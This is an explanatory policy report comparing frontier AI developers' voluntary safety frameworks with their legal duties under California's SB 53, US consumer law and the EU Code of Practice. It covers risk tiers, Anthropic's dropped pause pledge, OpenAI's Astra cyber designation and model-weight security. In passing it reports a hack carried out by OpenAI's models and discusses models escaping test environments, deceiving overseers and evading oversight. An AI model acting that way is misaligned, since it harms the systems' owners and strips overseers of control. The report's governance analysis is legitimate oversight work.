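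Whether a broken promise is misleading depends largely on when the company changes its policy. Suppose Anthropic decided in January to stop writing risk reports but left the promise to write them on its website. The promise may have been honest when Anthropic wrote that version of the policy the previous July, but by February it would arguably mislead readers about how the company was managing risk. If Anthropic instead changed the policy before it stopped writing the reports, it would have made no false statement.

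The ban therefore discourages a company from dropping a promise in secret but lets it do so in public. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon safety commitments "quietly". That is a fair description for a compliance framework, because a company must publish and justify any material change to it. But two months later Anthropic openly removed its voluntary policy's pledge to pause development, and SB 53 gave California no obvious ground to object.

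The law's good-faith exemption requires a company's statement to have been reasonable as well as sincere. A company that claims to monitor all internal use of its models, without checking whether it does, could lose the exemption even if its executives believed the claim. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators added this exemption when they amended the bill and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

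The ban may also lead companies to say less. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the safest course for a company is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't avoid it completely, because they must publish frameworks and transparency reports. But they don't have to give interviews or write voluntary policies, so the objection is stronger there. Companies can also avoid liability by beginning sentences with "we may", though readers can't tell from the wording alone why a company chose it.

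### Consumer protection and the FTC inquiry

US consumer-protection law is a second way to hold a company to its words. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so the company can't rely on good faith as it can under SB 53.

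In principle, this rule covers a promise in a voluntary safety policy. But it is hard to show that the promise matters to consumers, because few people choose a chatbot based on a promise about model weights in a long policy document. A regulator would have an easier case if the company repeated the promise in an advertisement or on a product page.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cited a New York Post report that the inquiry had been under way for months. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) said it concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts as well as potential harms.

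Two weeks later, on 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each runs to more than 50 pages. They ask for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's unnamed source also said that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify.

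Together, those documents would suit a deception case, because investigators could compare what a company told its customers with what it did. But the demands are only a way to gather evidence. At the start of October, the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that it broke state consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The suits mostly concern harm to children and other vulnerable users, so a ruling against OpenAI would do little to settle whether a promise in the Preparedness Framework counts as a claim to consumers. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack is more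 relevant to that question because it alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive.

The states are asking the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. That is much more than SB 53 could give them, and no state law on frontier AI contains such a rule. If a court granted the request, OpenAI would have a new legal duty that its competitors lacked, and an expert would have to count it as part of the minimum the law requires of OpenAI.

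A company that revokes a voluntary promise may thus still be liable for what people believed while the promise was in effect. Experts can currently say that such liability is possible, but not that it is established for technical safety policies.

### Cases that are hard to sort

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice is only choosing one way to comply with the AI Act, even though the signature looks like a voluntary promise. The expert should therefore classify the Code's measures individually and give no separate credit for the signature. Where the Code specifies a measure, the expert should count a signatory's promise to carry it out as required.

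Other parts of the Code leave the content to the company. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that signatories must define measurable risk tiers in advance, but decide for themselves how to categorise risk levels and which risks to accept. OpenAI must therefore have tiers under both European and Californian rules, but can choose what they contain. The article also observed in July 2025 that no company's framework fully covered the Code's four kinds of risk. For instance, Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. A signatory that fills such a gap is only meeting the Code's existing requirements.

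A promise is also harder to test when a law makes part of an existing voluntary practice compulsory. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that developers who already disclose the required information in system cards would meet SB 53's duty to publish transparency reports. That part of the system card became compulsory for large developers on 1 January 2026, while the rest stayed voluntary. The law requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, so a company that publishes the full results of a laboratory trial still goes beyond it.

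Promises are hardest to classify when they are narrower than the law in one respect and wider in another. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic says it uses the "plain meaning" of "catastrophic risk", and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. SB 53 sets a lower bar for the size of the harm. If a model gave expert-level help with a chemical attack that killed 60 people, the attack would count as a catastrophe under the statute but might not under Anthropic's definition.

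Anthropic's definition covers more ways harm can happen. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident in which a model takes one of several listed actions, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A disruption of the global balance of power would not qualify by itself. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, partly because fast progress in some fields could rapidly cause such a disruption.

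An expert therefore has to compare Anthropic's policy with the law separately on the size of the harm, the way it comes about and the models covered, rather than judge the policy as a whole, because the answer may differ for each. The definitions also affect how to read reassuring statements. A company could honestly report that a model poses no catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense of the term, even though the model poses one as the statute defines it.

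Compliance frameworks can contain similar mismatches. OpenAI gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of severe harm, while California's SB 53 also counts serious injuries. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says that its term "systemic risks" includes catastrophic risks under SB 53, so the framework covers those injuries too. A reader who relied only on the first passage would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had ignored them.

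### Are two documents justified?

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. The laws use different definitions and cover different models, so a single policy written to satisfy all of them would be hard to use. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to focus on the measures and risks it considers most important. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the laws' computing thresholds, so it can cover a dangerous model that falls below them.

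Safety policies also have to change quickly. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Changes to OpenAI's compliance framework take longer. Its legal department oversees them, and material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

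Penalties might also distort a company's judgement. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict rules had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the pressure would presumably grow if a finding of danger could lead to a fine as well as a delay.

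Critics reply that companies use the division to avoid being legally bound by their most useful promises. Gallagher describes Anthropic's arrangement as a "dual-track system", with a detailed policy that isn't legally binding and a vague one that is. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it requires so little.

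OpenAI's compliance framework gives this criticism some support. Its tables describe what a model in each tier can do and give examples, but they don't list the safeguards each tier requires. Differences between the laws may explain why OpenAI needs a separate document with its own definitions, but not why that document leaves out the safeguards.

SB 53 also weakens the excuse that a company must keep a promise in its voluntary policy so that it can change it quickly. The law lets a company change its framework and gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Anthropic already promises to publish each new version of its voluntary policy sooner than that, by the day it takes effect. By keeping a promise in the voluntary policy, Anthropic mainly avoids the risk of a fine if it breaks the promise before changing it.

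Gallagher would go further and have someone other than the companies write the standards, much as an independent board writes accounting rules in the United States. The article also gives Dean Ball's opposing view that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball's point applies better to thresholds for automated research, which Anthropic itself has struggled to define, than to a publication schedule. If Anthropic is confident that it can publish a risk report every six months, it would lose little by putting that promise in its compliance framework, where California could enforce it.

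## Judging risk tiers

Many promises in a safety framework take effect only when a model reaches a risk tier, a defined level of dangerous capability or risk. If a company sets a tier too high, or concludes that a model hasn't reached it, its safeguards may never apply. An expert therefore needs to judge the tier as well as the promises that depend on it.

### What the law asks

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to describe in its framework its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer could comply with a single threshold. The framework must also cover "applying mitigations" based on those assessments, and "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part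 of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company.

A developer sets its own thresholds, so it could write a framework that requires action only when a model can design a pandemic virus without human help, and then follow that framework fully. A company that sets a tier for automated AI research has arguably gone further than the law requires, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention such research.

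The EU's Code of Practice requires more of its signatories. Under Measure 4.1, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a signatory's risk tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and users can get round safeguards. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

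The Code also lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must set this level in advance, so that they can't adjust it when a release is due. But a signatory can still change its framework if it records how and why, and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days. An expert should therefore check whether a company changed a tier shortly before it assessed a model against that tier.

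The Code requires tiers for the four risks that every signatory must assess. One of these is harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has published no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing beforehand. It may be right, but the Code makes no exception for that reason. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain the missing tiers.

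OpenAI publishes three tiers for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive its overseers. It calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

### How the companies' tiers compare

Biological weapons and automated AI research make good test cases because all three leading developers have tiers for them. Google DeepMind calls its tiers "critical capability levels".

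| Document | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High: meaningful help for people with basic training to create a known threat. Critical: help for an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can do the whole job itself | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
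| OpenAI's compliance framework (May 2026) | Tier 1: little advantage over public sources, or minor help for experts. Tiers 2 and 3: close to High and Critical | No separate tiers; OpenAI treats self-improvement as part of loss of control |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. CB-2: a substitute for rare expertise in developing new ones | A model that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
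| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | AI that has substantially accelerated progress, or that can automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological tiers are similar, but a model could reach OpenAI's Tier 2 before Anthropic's CB-1. Tier 2 requires only that a novice could create a known threat. CB-1 also requires that the novice could deploy the weapon and that it has serious potential for catastrophic damage.

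CB-2 is more precise than the table's summary. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it covers a model that could enable a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, to develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's Tier 3 also includes a model that can produce a regulated biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. If the threat is already known, such a model could be in OpenAI's top tier without reaching CB-2.

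OpenAI and Anthropic both measure a model's help against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is sensible because if they compared each new model with its predecessor, a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model crossing the threshold.

One of the two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for its models to be able to replace all of its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's level for automation specifies roughly equal cost, so a model that costs three times as much as people could meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's.

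The other way is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic compares this rate with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models.

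Under this definition, AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the acceleration test isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. That target is defensible, but it means the tier gives a late warning. Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

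OpenAI's compliance framework is harder to apply to automated research. It describes its self-improvement tiers as not exploratory, but the tier descriptions refer to "complex projects" and to evading oversight, and never mention AI research. An expert who wants to know when OpenAI would consider its research automated has to consult the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

### Four checks on a tier

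An expert can check a tier by asking whether anyone can measure it, who decides that a model has reached it, which safeguards follow, and whether the company can go ahead without them.

Risk is hard to measure even when a tier is clearly defined. OpenAI uses tests that stand in for the real danger, and acknowledges that these can help rule out a tier but can't establish that a model has reached it. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert opinion and attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model.

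Anthropic described running into the same problem in its post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company wrote that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

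A company can make a tier easier to check by announcing which test results would count as reaching it. If it doesn't, an expert can ask what evidence would have led it to the opposite conclusion. If the company can't answer, outsiders can't reproduce its judgement.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, and needs their approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

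Insiders know the models best, but they also work for a company that wants to release them. Changes in staff can matter as much as the formal rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. An expert should ask who carried out a particular assessment rather than rely on a team's name in a policy.

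Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI's compliance framework about which safeguards each tier requires. For a CB-1 model, it promises at least its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways round them, and security measures. For a CB-2 model, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

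The promises for automated research mostly concern monitoring inside the company. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also aimed to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the participants in its public reward programme did. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared an automated attack system with the reward programmes it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The result is specific and useful, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the outcome.

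The most important check is whether a company can proceed without the safeguards. OpenAI promises in its compliance framework not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds a level that OpenAI itself decides is acceptable. Anthropic changed its position on this in February 2026.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a dangerous level before the matching safeguards were ready. It described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

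Many people took this pledge to be unconditional, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an exception in the small print. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding.

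Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. It also divided the safeguards into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One recommendation is security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic had previously presented this as its own commitment for more capable models.

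Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe. If the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do leading safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

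Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company would also eventually need some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. It cited research by the think tank RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

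Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Another reason for the change, he wrote, was that the old rules created pressure to find that models weren't dangerous.

The last threshold decision under the old policy shows how fine these judgements had become. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the duty to make a detailed case for safety once a model crossed it, and kept only the higher threshold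 for a dramatic acceleration. The timing invites suspicion, but Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for clearly more capable models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

Williams and Freund ended up with a fairly positive view of the change, but they also make the case against it. They argue that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning because it is costly, they argue, while a report that admits high risk but justifies deployment won't cause the same alarm. They add that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

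They were persuaded because the old pledge probably wouldn't have held. They preferred an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would abandon under pressure, and they valued the new risk reports and public safety goals. But they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys especially capable models.

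That last objection exposes a gap in Anthropic's argument. Fear of falling behind can justify making a pause depend on what competitors do if the pause would set the company back significantly, but getting board approval would take very little time. Pauses also differ in how far they set a company back. In August 2026 OpenAI halted some of the work on its most advanced model for safety reasons and still released it within a month. An open-ended wait for security measures that nobody has yet invented would be a far greater setback, and Anthropic's argument is strongest for that kind of pause.

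### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, contains promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

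If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These promises do not cover biological weapons. If a model reached CB-2 without crossing the research threshold, Anthropic's policy would require stronger protections, but the company has not promised to pause if they weren't ready. It says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so. A company can pause without a policy that says so, so an expert should class the statement as an aim.

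The promises that remain are voluntary and revocable. But Anthropic has also signed the EU's Code, and Measure 4.2 forbids signatories to proceed with a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. A version of the pledge that Anthropic dropped from its own policy therefore remains in European law. This version is weaker in one respect, because Anthropic writes the criteria. However, the measure refers to risks "stemming from the model", so the AI Office could object if Anthropic justified a dangerous model mainly by pointing to equally dangerous competitors.

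By November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was arguing for legislation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". His support for legislation partly meets the demand that Anthropic push for regulation, but it doesn't restore the company's own pledge.

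Anthropic may since have activated part of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, attributes this to the Financial Times, but such a second-hand report is weak evidence. An expert would need Anthropic's own statement to establish which part it activated and what the company must now do.

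### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach Critical, the top risk tier, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

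On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

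| Step | Did a law require it? |
|---|---|
| Assessing Astra's cyber capabilities before release | Yes. The Code required it, and SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its compliance framework, which promises such tests |
| Designating it Critical | No. The term comes from the voluntary Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI also had to compare Astra with the tiers in its compliance framework |
| Pausing internal work | Not under SB 53. The Code required OpenAI to act if it judged the risk unacceptable, or likely to become so soon |
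| Limiting access to cyber capabilities | Only as far as necessary to keep the risk acceptable by OpenAI's own criteria |
| Publishing a summary of the risk assessment with the release | Yes, under SB 53 |

The pause is the best evidence that OpenAI's tiers influence its decisions. It interrupted work on a flagship model, and no state law on frontier AI clearly required it. OpenAI applies the compliance framework's process only to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. Astra was therefore largely outside that process before its release, even though SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use more generally.

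But the pause doesn't show that the safeguards came in time. OpenAI promised safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so they need to be in place before the model acquires the capability. OpenAI found the first signs in a model it was already using internally. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training and test records to learn when Astra became that capable and which protections it had then. The pause also followed the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models, so the tier may not have been the only cause. OpenAI has said its tighter controls were not solely a response to the hack.

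The designation also creates a problem under the Code. Tier 3 is the highest tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026, and its definition closely matches what OpenAI said Astra could do. If Astra is in Tier 3, the framework has no higher cyber tier for it to reach, although the Code requires at least one. OpenAI would have to add a tier, and an expert can check any later version for it.

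OpenAI said in August that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the original thresholds. A rewrite may improve the thresholds, which date partly from 2023, but it could also make Astra's successors look safer simply because the thresholds changed. Anyone comparing these models should assess each one against both the old and new definitions.

### Claude Opus 5.5

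Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company found that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new types.

The finding on CB-1 committed Anthropic to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. This changed little in practice, because Anthropic had already introduced ASL-3 protections for its most capable models in May 2025. SB 53 required the company to assess the model as its compliance framework specifies and to publish a summary of the results. The Code also required it to determine that the risks were acceptable before selling the model in the EU. Neither required Anthropic to set the CB-1 threshold where it did or to match that threshold with ASL-3 protections.

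The finding on CB-2 deserves closer scrutiny because it meant Anthropic did not have to add the extra protections, and it is hard to verify. A written test can measure what a model knows, but not whether it can replace one of a few hundred specialists over a long project. Testing that directly would take skilled teams working with and without the model, and a realistic test would be dangerous. An expert should therefore look for evidence from the parts of the work that researchers can safely study, and ask how Anthropic got from those results to a conclusion about the whole.

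Anthropic had less reason to avoid a CB-2 finding under version 3.4 than under the old policy, because the finding would no longer have implied a possible pause. This makes the negative result somewhat easier to believe, but it also means a positive result would have had less effect.

Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May, four months before the release, to "better track the threat model of concern". It publishes a marked-up copy showing the changes, so an outside biologist can ask whether Opus 5.5 would also have stayed below the earlier threshold.

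## Judging security claims

Many of the safeguards tied to a risk tier work only while the developer controls the model. Classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, for example, run on the developer's servers, and a thief who copies the model weights can run the model without them. A developer that concludes a dangerous model is safe to release is therefore relying partly on its own security, which outsiders can rarely see.

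### What needs protecting, and from whom

Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense, but to use the stolen model would need its architecture, which the weights might reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

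Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets. They take up terabytes, so copying them is slow and conspicuous, and most staff can use a model without being able to read the whole file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal research ideas and points out that some ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose the knowledge a competitor needs to build a similar model.

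Training systems need protection against tampering as well as theft, because someone who alters the training data can change how a model behaves without copying it. Developers also have to keep models from escaping their test environments. The Hugging Face hack showed that a company has to defend against its own models as well as outsiders, employees and contractors.

### RAND's five security levels

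RAND sorted attackers into groups by skill and resources. It defined a security level to match each group and gave a preliminary list of measures for reaching that level.

| Level | Attackers that the security should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber organisations |
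| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations, comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of what is publicly known |

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and drew on their estimates of which attackers could carry out each method of attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, gives the number of methods as 38. The published scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The levels are based on informed opinion, not on attempted thefts.

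That opinion also dates from 2024. A criminal gang with a model like GPT-6 Astra might now carry out attacks that once needed a state's resources, so measures that met level 3 in 2024 may not stop the same gang today.

RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a company could reach level 4 and still fail to keep a model inside its test environment.

There is little public evidence of which level each developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. The speaker acknowledged that this information isn't public. Researchers have only begun to write detailed requirements for level 5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

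### The legal minimum

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the text in AGORA. The law doesn't specify which attackers the security must stop, so a developer could comply by describing weak security accurately and keeping to it. SB 53 also has no rule on test environments. Its closest requirement is that a company describe how it manages risk from internal use.

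The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to defend at least against non-state outsiders and insiders, including their own models. They must also consider "other expected threat actors", given what their models can do or soon will. A signatory whose model would interest a foreign intelligence service might therefore have to plan for that service too.

The Code's appendix on security, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists specific measures for meeting this goal. A signatory keeps a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights, and sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. It reviews who has access at least every six months, carries out background checks, checks training data for tampering, and runs models in isolated environments called sandboxes. It may use other measures, but must then explain to the AI Office how they achieve the same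 objectives.

The minimum is roughly RAND's level 3, the first level meant to stop insiders. The Code doesn't require any particular RAND level, but it mentions RAND's report as guidance that signatories can use to describe their security.

A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little that isn't already available. As open models improve, a company's older models may become exempt. If the company promises to keep guarding them to the same standard, that promise may then go beyond what the Code requires.

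### What the companies promise

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches passages from companies' public documents with the measures in the Code's third draft. It is a useful starting point for finding out which measures a company had already adopted, although the Code and the companies' documents have changed since.

The table below compares more recent promises. The entries for Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, and for the earlier of Anthropic's two versions, come from the passages METR collected in December 2025.

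| Document | Attackers it names | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compliance framework | None | "Appropriate" measures, with a list of examples |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version of May 2025: criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes using untargeted attacks. Version of July 2026: no such list | To maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
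| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Those matching RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on the model's capabilities | To reach the recommended level, or security it otherwise judges adequate |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework | A "motivated non-state actor" | Security sufficient to stop that attacker from stealing critical model information |
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Restricted access, encryption and tests by simulated attackers |

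Of the three leading developers, OpenAI gives the longest list of security measures. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them, and may require several people to approve that access. It also screens staff and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections "by default". OpenAI's headings closely follow those in the Code's appendix, so an expert should treat most of the list as measures the Code requires of signatories.

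Multi-party approval is an exception, because the Code's appendix doesn't mention it. It helps against insiders, since a thief would need to recruit or deceive a second person. It may also be one of the few promises that go beyond the law and still bind OpenAI, because the company put it in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. But OpenAI gives it only as an example of an access control, so it could argue that other controls would do.

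The most important omission is which attackers the security is meant to stop. OpenAI says its security protects critical assets from unauthorised access, which could describe level 2 or level 4. The fuller framework it gives the AI Office should name the attackers, because the Code requires signatories to specify them.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its ASL-3 protections were meant to stop. It first put those protections into effect the same month. The list had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat it was concerned about required many people to have access to a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get it through a widely usable trick for bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It added that few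 employees would be capable of stealing the model.

The first part of that argument is weak because an insider who posted the weights online would give many people an unguarded model at once. RAND counts at least one case in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. The argument about the small number of capable employees is better, but one such employee would be enough to leak the weights.

The Code makes no exception for sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic's legal duties in Europe may be stricter than its voluntary standard was. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic summarises ASL-3 security as "a number of noteworthy security controls", so a reader can't tell from the policy whether sophisticated insiders are still excluded.

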